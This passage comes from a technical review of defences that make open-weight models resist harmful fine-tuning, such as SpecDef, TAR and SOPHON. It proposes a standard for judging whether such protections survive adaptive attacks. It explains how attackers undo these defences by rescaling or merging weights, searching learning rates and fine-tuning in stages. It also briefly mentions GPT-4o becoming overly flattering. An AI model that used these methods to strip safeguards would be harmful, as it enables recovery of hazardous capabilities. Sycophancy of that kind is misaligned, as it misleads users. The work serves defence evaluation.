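An owner can also sharpen the curvature without retraining the network. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues do this in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) with a reparameterisation called spectral deformation, or SpecDef. It multiplies the largest singular values of a few weight matrices by a factor α and adds layers that cancel the effect on the output. The researchers prove that the strongest curvature of the loss is at least the largest singular value of a chosen weight matrix times factors that depend on the rest of the network.

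Suppose a network computes abX, the attacker wants it to compute 2X, and the loss is ½(ab − 2)². At a = b = 1, the curvature is 1 for both weights. If the owner changes a to 10⁶ and b to 10⁻⁶, the output stays the same but the curvature along b becomes 10¹². Plain gradient descent needs a step size below about 2 × 10⁻¹² to remain stable. At that step size, a weight elsewhere in the network with a value and gradient near 1 would not change, because 32-bit arithmetic would round the update away.

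Adam instead overshoots the target of 2 by a wide margin. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, its first update changes b by about 10⁻⁵, which changes ab by about 10.

SpecDef hardly affects ordinary use. Scores on standard language benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point, even with α at one billion. Applying it to ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds.

In the main test, Rosati and colleagues started with a Llama-3.1-8B model that an earlier method had made to forget hazardous biology. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning brought its score on biology questions back to 60% within 20 to 120 updates, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef applied to five layers at α = 10,000, every run collapsed at all five learning rates, usually within about ten updates. A run counted as collapsed once perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, had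 doubled. Every earlier defence in the comparison failed at one or more learning rates. TAR, for example, kept the score at 31% for 510 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but failed after about 66 updates at 10⁻⁵.

Smaller values of α can help the attacker. The next table shows harmful fine-tuning of an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Each run stopped when the harmfulness score passed 60% or the model collapsed.

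| α | Average updates before stopping | Average final score | Collapsed runs, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 293 | 62% | None |
| 1,000 | 33 | 67% | At least one |
| 10,000 | 13 | 62% | At least one |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 4% | All |

With α = 1,000, the average attack was about nine times as fast as with no defence. Rosati and colleagues explain that SpecDef also enlarges the gradients, which speeds up training as long as the steps remain stable. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' argument that curvature alone does not slow an attack. At much larger values of α, training collapsed even with three optimisers that account for curvature.

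SpecDef does not distinguish between source and target data, so the released model is hard to fine-tune for any purpose, including harmless ones. An NTL owner who wants customers to fine-tune on the source domain would need a more selective version, which Rosati and colleagues leave to future work.

### What the limit theorem covers

SpecDef preserves the network's outputs, so an attacker who knows how can still use the unprotected function. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge that SpecDef is not secure against such an attacker, and prove a limit that applies to a wider class of defences.

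The first of the proof's two parts shows that only changes to the weight matrices can raise the curvature without bound while preserving the outputs. It assumes a feed-forward network, inputs of limited size, and activation functions that do not magnify differences between their inputs and have similarly well-behaved derivatives. Extending the result to modern architectures requires further conditions.

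The other part concerns how much larger an attacker must make the model to undo the change. If M is the largest singular value of any weight matrix, an informed attacker can reduce it to M^(1/k) with a model about k times as large. For M = 1,000,000, doubling the model's size reduces it to 1,000, and making the model six times as large reduces it to 10. The owner has to square M to make the attacker double k for the same result.

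Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef with α = 10,000,000 to every layer of SmolLM2, a language model with 360 million weights. Undoing it raised memory use from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per update from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That is a real burden for a hobbyist, but a small one for anyone who can afford to train a large model.

The theorem shows that this much extra size is enough, but an attack that needs less may exist, so owners cannot treat the linear overhead as a guaranteed minimum. The theorem is about singular values rather than training speed, so the evidence that training becomes fast again comes partly from experiments.

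Rosati and colleagues conclude that the attack works against any defence that tries to maximise training time. This conclusion goes beyond the two theorems and also relies on their arguments that owners cannot reliably trap an attacker in a bad local minimum or move the weights far enough from a good solution. Plateaus that change the network's outputs and pruning that removes useful features do not fit neatly into the class the theorems cover.

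### More updates or more examples

Condition-number immunisation, plateaus and SpecDef mainly increase the number of training steps an attacker needs. Training makes less progress with each pass through the data, but the attacker can respond with more passes, a better optimiser or a different version of the weights, without labelling more pictures. Having few labels can still make a slow start worse if the attacker stops early or uses weight decay, a common penalty on large weights. A head that depends on weak features needs large weights, so the penalty may keep it from using those features until there is more data.

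BECON's one test with different numbers of examples does not separate the effect of few examples from the effect of few updates. Nguyen and colleagues applied BECON to a model that had forgotten hazardous biology, then retrained the model on a few examples of the forgotten material. With 60 examples, accuracy on biology questions returned to 63% without BECON and only 36% with it. Each update used four examples, so one pass took only 15 updates, and more passes might have closed the gap.

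ArchLock is meant to prevent an attacker who keeps the architecture from reaching good target performance within either budget. Pruning with the Fisher term is the most plausible way to raise the sample budget, because it can force the attacker to relearn features that an ordinary network would already have. Ding and colleagues vary the number of examples but keep the number of epochs fixed, so an attacker with 73 USPS digits gets 30 updates, while one with all 7,291 gets 870. Under those conditions, a pruned network that merely learns slowly would also score badly. Training it on the same 73 digits until its accuracy stopped rising would show whether it needs more examples.

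## What a protection that survives adaptation must show

With the Adam optimiser, SOPHON's network performed worse than a new one after 5,000 updates but better after 12,500. Whether it "resists fine-tuning" therefore depends on how long the attacker trains. It also depends on which attacks the evaluator tries and what the result is compared with. A useful standard has to specify the training length, the attacks and the comparison in advance.

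### A definition of survival

Let F be a family of attacks. Each attack is a complete recipe, covering which weights to train, the optimiser, the learning rate, the number of restarts and any change to the network beforehand. Write A(θ; n, t) for the highest target accuracy that any attack in F reaches from the weights θ with n labelled target examples and t updates. Let S be the attacker's alternative starting points, which always include random weights and may include other public models. The protection survives up to a sample budget N and a step budget T if

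A(θ; n, t) ≤ max over s in S of A(s; n, t) + ε, for every n ≤ N and t ≤ T,

where ε is a small allowance for noise. In words, nobody within those budgets gains by starting from the released model.

Ding and colleagues set nearly the same goal for an owner, that fine-tuning the released network should not produce a better model than training from scratch. But their metric, SLC-AUC, sums gains and losses across sample sizes, and a protection survives only if it holds at each budget separately.

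An evaluator also needs to run every attack on an unprotected network, because at some budgets even that network would pass the test. In the SOPHON experiments, for example, the unprotected network trailed one trained from scratch after 250 updates. Very large budgets have the same problem, because training from scratch eventually catches up. The test is informative only at budgets where the unprotected network beats the alternatives.

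Adding public models to S makes the standard easier to meet. If an equally good unprotected network is free to download, the protected one gives the attacker nothing extra, however weak its protection is. Including public models is therefore a poor test of the protection itself, though it is sensible when judging a release, so an evaluator should report results both with and without them. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI compared fine-tuned versions of it with other open-weight models, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes.

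### The model has to stay useful

The first condition is that source accuracy stays close to that of an ordinary network. The definition only requires weights to be no better than random ones, so random weights would otherwise meet it perfectly. CUPI-domain fails this condition on DomainNet, where it ruined the network for both domains.

The second condition is that permitted fine-tuning still works. SpecDef fails this condition because it hampers training on every kind of data. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), an earlier attempt to define what a defence for language models must achieve, calls this condition "trainability". A protected model should improve on a harmless task about as much as an unprotected one, in about as many updates. The paper recommends testing this on tasks the model does badly at first, so that it has room to improve.

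It treats trainability as optional, because a model that nobody can fine-tune is still protected. But it also warns that even people who want to train such a model for something harmless would have a strong incentive to undo the defence. Whether an NTL owner needs to preserve trainability depends on what customers were promised. A face-recognition network sealed inside a camera may never need more training, but a general feature extractor is worth little if customers can't train it further.

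Fine-tuning on permitted data can also make the forbidden task easier to recover. TransNTL restored much of the target accuracy with source data alone, and a network that starts on a plateau may leave it during permitted training. The family F should therefore include two-stage attacks that fine-tune first on permitted data and then on target data.

### A new head must not be enough

Third, the protection must withstand attackers who have very few labels. If the target pictures still form one tight cluster per class, ten labelled pictures can be enough to label all ten clusters, and protecting the head will not help. CUTI-domain fails in much this way on USPS digits, where a new head on its frozen features did almost as well as one on an unprotected network.

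This condition follows from the definition, because training a new head is one of the attacks in F. It still deserves a separate test, which takes little compute and can rule out a protection before anyone runs full fine-tuning. The evaluator should vary the number of labeled examples, starting from one per class, and try heads with more than one layer, which can separate classes that a linear head cannot.

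High accuracy with a new head shows that the protection failed only if it exceeds the accuracy of alternatives such as training from scratch. On CIFAR-10, the NTL network with a new head was still less accurate than a network trained from scratch. Low accuracy with a new head is even less conclusive, because training every weight can succeed where a new head fails, as it did with H-NTL and CUPI-domain.

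### Learning rates, optimisers and long runs

A protection has to resist fine-tuning at the attacker's best settings, which may differ from the best settings for an ordinary network. Deng and colleagues tested SOPHON at five learning rates and judged two, 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, suitable because training from scratch and fine-tuning the original network both converged fairly quickly there. SOPHON resisted fine-tuning at both rates. They considered 10⁻² too large for fine-tuning, but that was the rate at which some runs seem to have recovered much of the accuracy.

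The clearest evidence on learning rates comes from language models. When Rosati and colleagues tested SpecDef in February 2026, they also took models with earlier protections and retrained them on hazardous biology, at up to five learning rates. Each run ended when the model scored above 60% on biology questions, when it collapsed, or, apparently, when it reached 510 updates. The table gives the average number of updates for some of the models, with the final score in brackets. ELM and RMU are meant to make a model forget a subject, and RepNoise, like TAR, is meant to resist fine-tuning.

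| Model | 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no defence | 93 (60.7%) | 30 (65.1%) | 20 (62.9%) | 10 (60.9%) |
| ELM | 120 (60.7%) | 33 (63.5%) | 23 (62.1%) | 20 (67.1%) |
| RMU | 510 (55.8%) | 40 (62.5%) | 30 (63.4%) | 23 (65.1%) |
| RepNoise | 510 (46.8%) | 40 (62.9%) | 30 (62.7%) | 33 (65.0%) |
| TAR | 510 (30.7%) | 126 (60.9%) | 66 (63.8%) | 66 (61.8%) |
| Deep Ignorance, filtered | – | – | 510 (47.6%) | 126 (61.8%) |

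TAR looks excellent at the smallest learning rate because its score started at 29.0% and hardly moved. A researcher who tested only 10⁻⁶ would have reported that three defences worked, while testing only 10⁻⁵ would have led them to report that the filtered Deep Ignorance model held. That model failed at the highest rate in the comparison, so an even higher rate might have broken it faster.

The fairest comparison is between each model's fastest runs, which took 66 updates for TAR and 10 for the model with no defence. Part of that gap is because TAR started from a lower score. Finding the right learning rate takes the attacker little compute, since five runs of 510 updates total only 2,550 updates, and the attacker can stop the slow runs early.

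These results appear to conflict with the claim in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that TAR was the first method to withstand the red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break it) that its developers considered. Both can be true, because robustness to one set of attacks implies little about robustness to another.

It also matters which weights the attacker trains. According to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, most earlier defences for language models target parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which restricts how the weights can change. When the attacker trained every weight, models protected with two of these defences, Vaccine and Booster, complied with 72.6% and 57.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. A model with ordinary safety training complied with 56.0%, so neither defence helped.

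Attack data should vary too. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* requires a defense to resist new examples of the kind the owner used, and ideally other kinds of harm. An NTL evaluator could attack with target pictures from a collection the owner did not use, since the owner cannot choose what the attacker downloads.

### The fastest version of the same network

An attacker can rescale the released weights before training them. In an image network with ReLU units, the attacker can multiply the weights and bias entering a unit by 8 and divide the weights leaving it by 8. Every output stays the same, but the gradients change. In a language model, the attention layers compare "query" and "key" vectors by multiplying them together, so scaling one up and the other down by the same factor also leaves the output unchanged. This rescaling takes one pass over those weights and needs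 no data or training, yet it was enough for the filtered Deep Ignorance model to match the unfiltered one on its training questions.

As Rosati and colleagues point out, a bound based on a property these changes preserve can guarantee no more updates than the fastest version needs. F should therefore include the rewrites that take little compute, with that compute reported separately from the training updates. These rewrites include rescaling, merging neighbouring linear layers (which undoes SpecDef in its plain form), and giving small random values to dead units.

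### An evaluator who knows the defence

A protection must at least be tested with a search over standard attack settings. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran such a search on 21 open-weight language models, five of which had added defences. For each pairing of a model with one of nine attacks, they tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than 10%. They rated harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how compliant, specific and convincing the answers were. Every model's harmfulness score exceeded 0.74 under at least one attack.

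The 10% limit prevents false alarms. Without it, the search selected some models that complied with every request but had lost much of their ability, and such models may be of little use to a criminal. NTL doesn't need an equivalent limit because target accuracy already measures what the attacker wants.

A standard search may still miss the weakness of a particular defence. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* therefore calls for attacks designed around the defence being tested. If a defence assumes gradient descent, for example, researchers should try Newton's method, which uses curvature to choose its steps. By the same reasoning, they could regrow the missing weights of a pruned network, or take SOPHON's lowest-scoring label as its answer when accuracy falls below chance.

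Who does the testing also matters. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) observes that papers introducing defences for language models often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best resist only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. The inventor of a defence has less reason than a rival to keep looking for a successful attack after the first few fail.

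However, the attacker's budgets should include everything used in the search. If an attacker has 100 labelled pictures and trains on 80 while using 20 to choose between learning rates, the sample budget is 100. The step budget should likewise include the updates in abandoned runs. The baseline needs an equally thorough search, because the best of 40 noisy results is likely to beat a single run even when the two starting points are equally good.

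No finite set of tests can show that a protection survives every attack in a large family. Careful evaluators can report that a search of a stated size found no attack that gave an advantage, which is weaker than a proof but much more than most NTL papers provide.

### Slow training does not make labels scarce

The definition has separate limits for samples and steps because a defence can make an attacker need more of one without needing more of the other. Suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and the owner shrinks the second feature, so the attacker has to train a linear head on x₁ and δx₂. Two examples determine both weights. The input (1, 0) has output 1, so w₁ = 1, and the input (0, 1) has output 1, so w₂ = 1/δ.

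With squared error and a step size of 1, gradient descent finds w₁ in one update. The error on the second example shrinks more slowly, since each update multiplies it by 1 − δ².

| δ | Examples needed | Updates until the error is below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 459 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 46,050 |

The owner has made training about 46,000 times as long, but the attacker still needs to label only two examples. An attacker with only the first example cannot learn w₂, however many updates they run. The linear theory of Zheng and colleagues has the same limitation when the feature extractor is invertible.

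To make an attacker need more labels, an owner has to remove something that the attacker can recover only from data. In the linear model of Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, fine-tuning needed about 96 samples when pre-training had missed 5 of the 50 relevant inputs. If it had missed 20, the same formula would give 234, not far below the 265 needed to train from scratch. This is difficult for NTL because the source task often needs the features that the owner would have to remove.

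Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They find it unclear how much the need for training data would hinder attackers.

### Deterrence and security

One can object that survival is too strict a standard, because a protection that stops most people has some value even if an expert can defeat it. For a large language model, however, training from scratch costs so much that no known defence comes close to removing the advantage an attacker gains by starting from the protected model. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that a defence can at best make the work sufficiently onerous.

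In their work on convergence rates, Rosati and colleagues distinguish a safety regime from a security regime. In the safety regime there is no adversary, and the owner wants to prevent accidents, such as a customer wiping out a model's refusals while training it on something harmless. In the security regime, somebody is trying to break the protection. A defence like SpecDef can help prevent accidents, but the limit theorem rules out relying on it against an adversary. They write that even a large training cost deters only attackers with little skill or money.

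The objection is right about accidents and casual misuse, but it does not require a different definition. Deterrence can mean survival up to a small N and T, which an owner can state and others can check. It can also mean a delay that leaves the attacker better off than the alternatives, in which case the owner should report the delay, measured from the fastest attack on each model. TAR's delay in the relearning table was 56 updates.

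A delay deters attackers more if each of them has to repair the model separately. Casper and colleagues report that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Once one skilled person uploads a repaired model, everyone else can use it without training. A popular model therefore needs a protection that holds against its most capable attacker. A specialised classifier sold to a few dozen companies is easier to protect, because each customer would probably have to repair it alone, and even a modest repair may cost more than a second licence.

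### Protection that does not rest on the weights

The most direct alternative is to keep the weights on a server and let customers send their inputs to it. The owner can then watch for misuse and correct mistakes. When an update made GPT-4o too flattering in April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. However, customers who only have server access cannot work offline, keep their data private or study the model. An owner who eventually wants to publish the weights can first open access in stages and look for misuse, since publication cannot be undone.

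A compromise is to run some layers on the customer's device and the rest on the owner's server. Casper and colleagues say that attackers can easily reconstruct small hidden parts of small models, and that researchers do not yet understand how the difficulty grows with the size of the model or the share of it that is hidden. The split also adds delay, because the device must exchange data with the server once per picture for a classifier and at every generation step for a language model or image generator.

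Keys and special hardware restrict who can run a model. Ding and colleagues point out that a customer with a key gets full access and can misuse the model as freely as before. Hardware locking ties the model to certified chips. Casper and colleagues expect it to help only in niche applications, because the equipment is specialised and hard to fit into a changing ecosystem. Smart cameras may be one such niche, since the same company supplies the model and the device.

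The owner could also release encrypted weights and use homomorphic encryption, which allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers. Customers would run the model themselves, but only the owner could encrypt the inputs, so customers would have to send the owner a request for each one. Existing systems can in practice handle models with tens of millions of weights. That excludes large language models, but it is about the size of the CAFormer network in the SOPHON experiments, which has 53.9 million.

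Filtering the pre-training data prevents a model from learning the forbidden material. O'Brien and colleagues' filter used less than 1% of the model's training computation, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering and does little about simpler tendencies, such as toxic language. A filter that OpenAI's researchers tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. Even when filtering succeeds, a model that knows nothing about biological threats can still answer questions about them if the user supplies a textbook or scientific paper.

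Filtering offers much less protection for image classifiers. The unprotected network in the SOPHON experiments had never learned the CIFAR-10 task, yet starting from it gave the attacker a large advantage over starting from random weights. That advantage came from general visual features, which an owner cannot filter out without also harming the source task. An owner who wants a network to recognise faces but not infer race also cannot filter the faces out of the training data.
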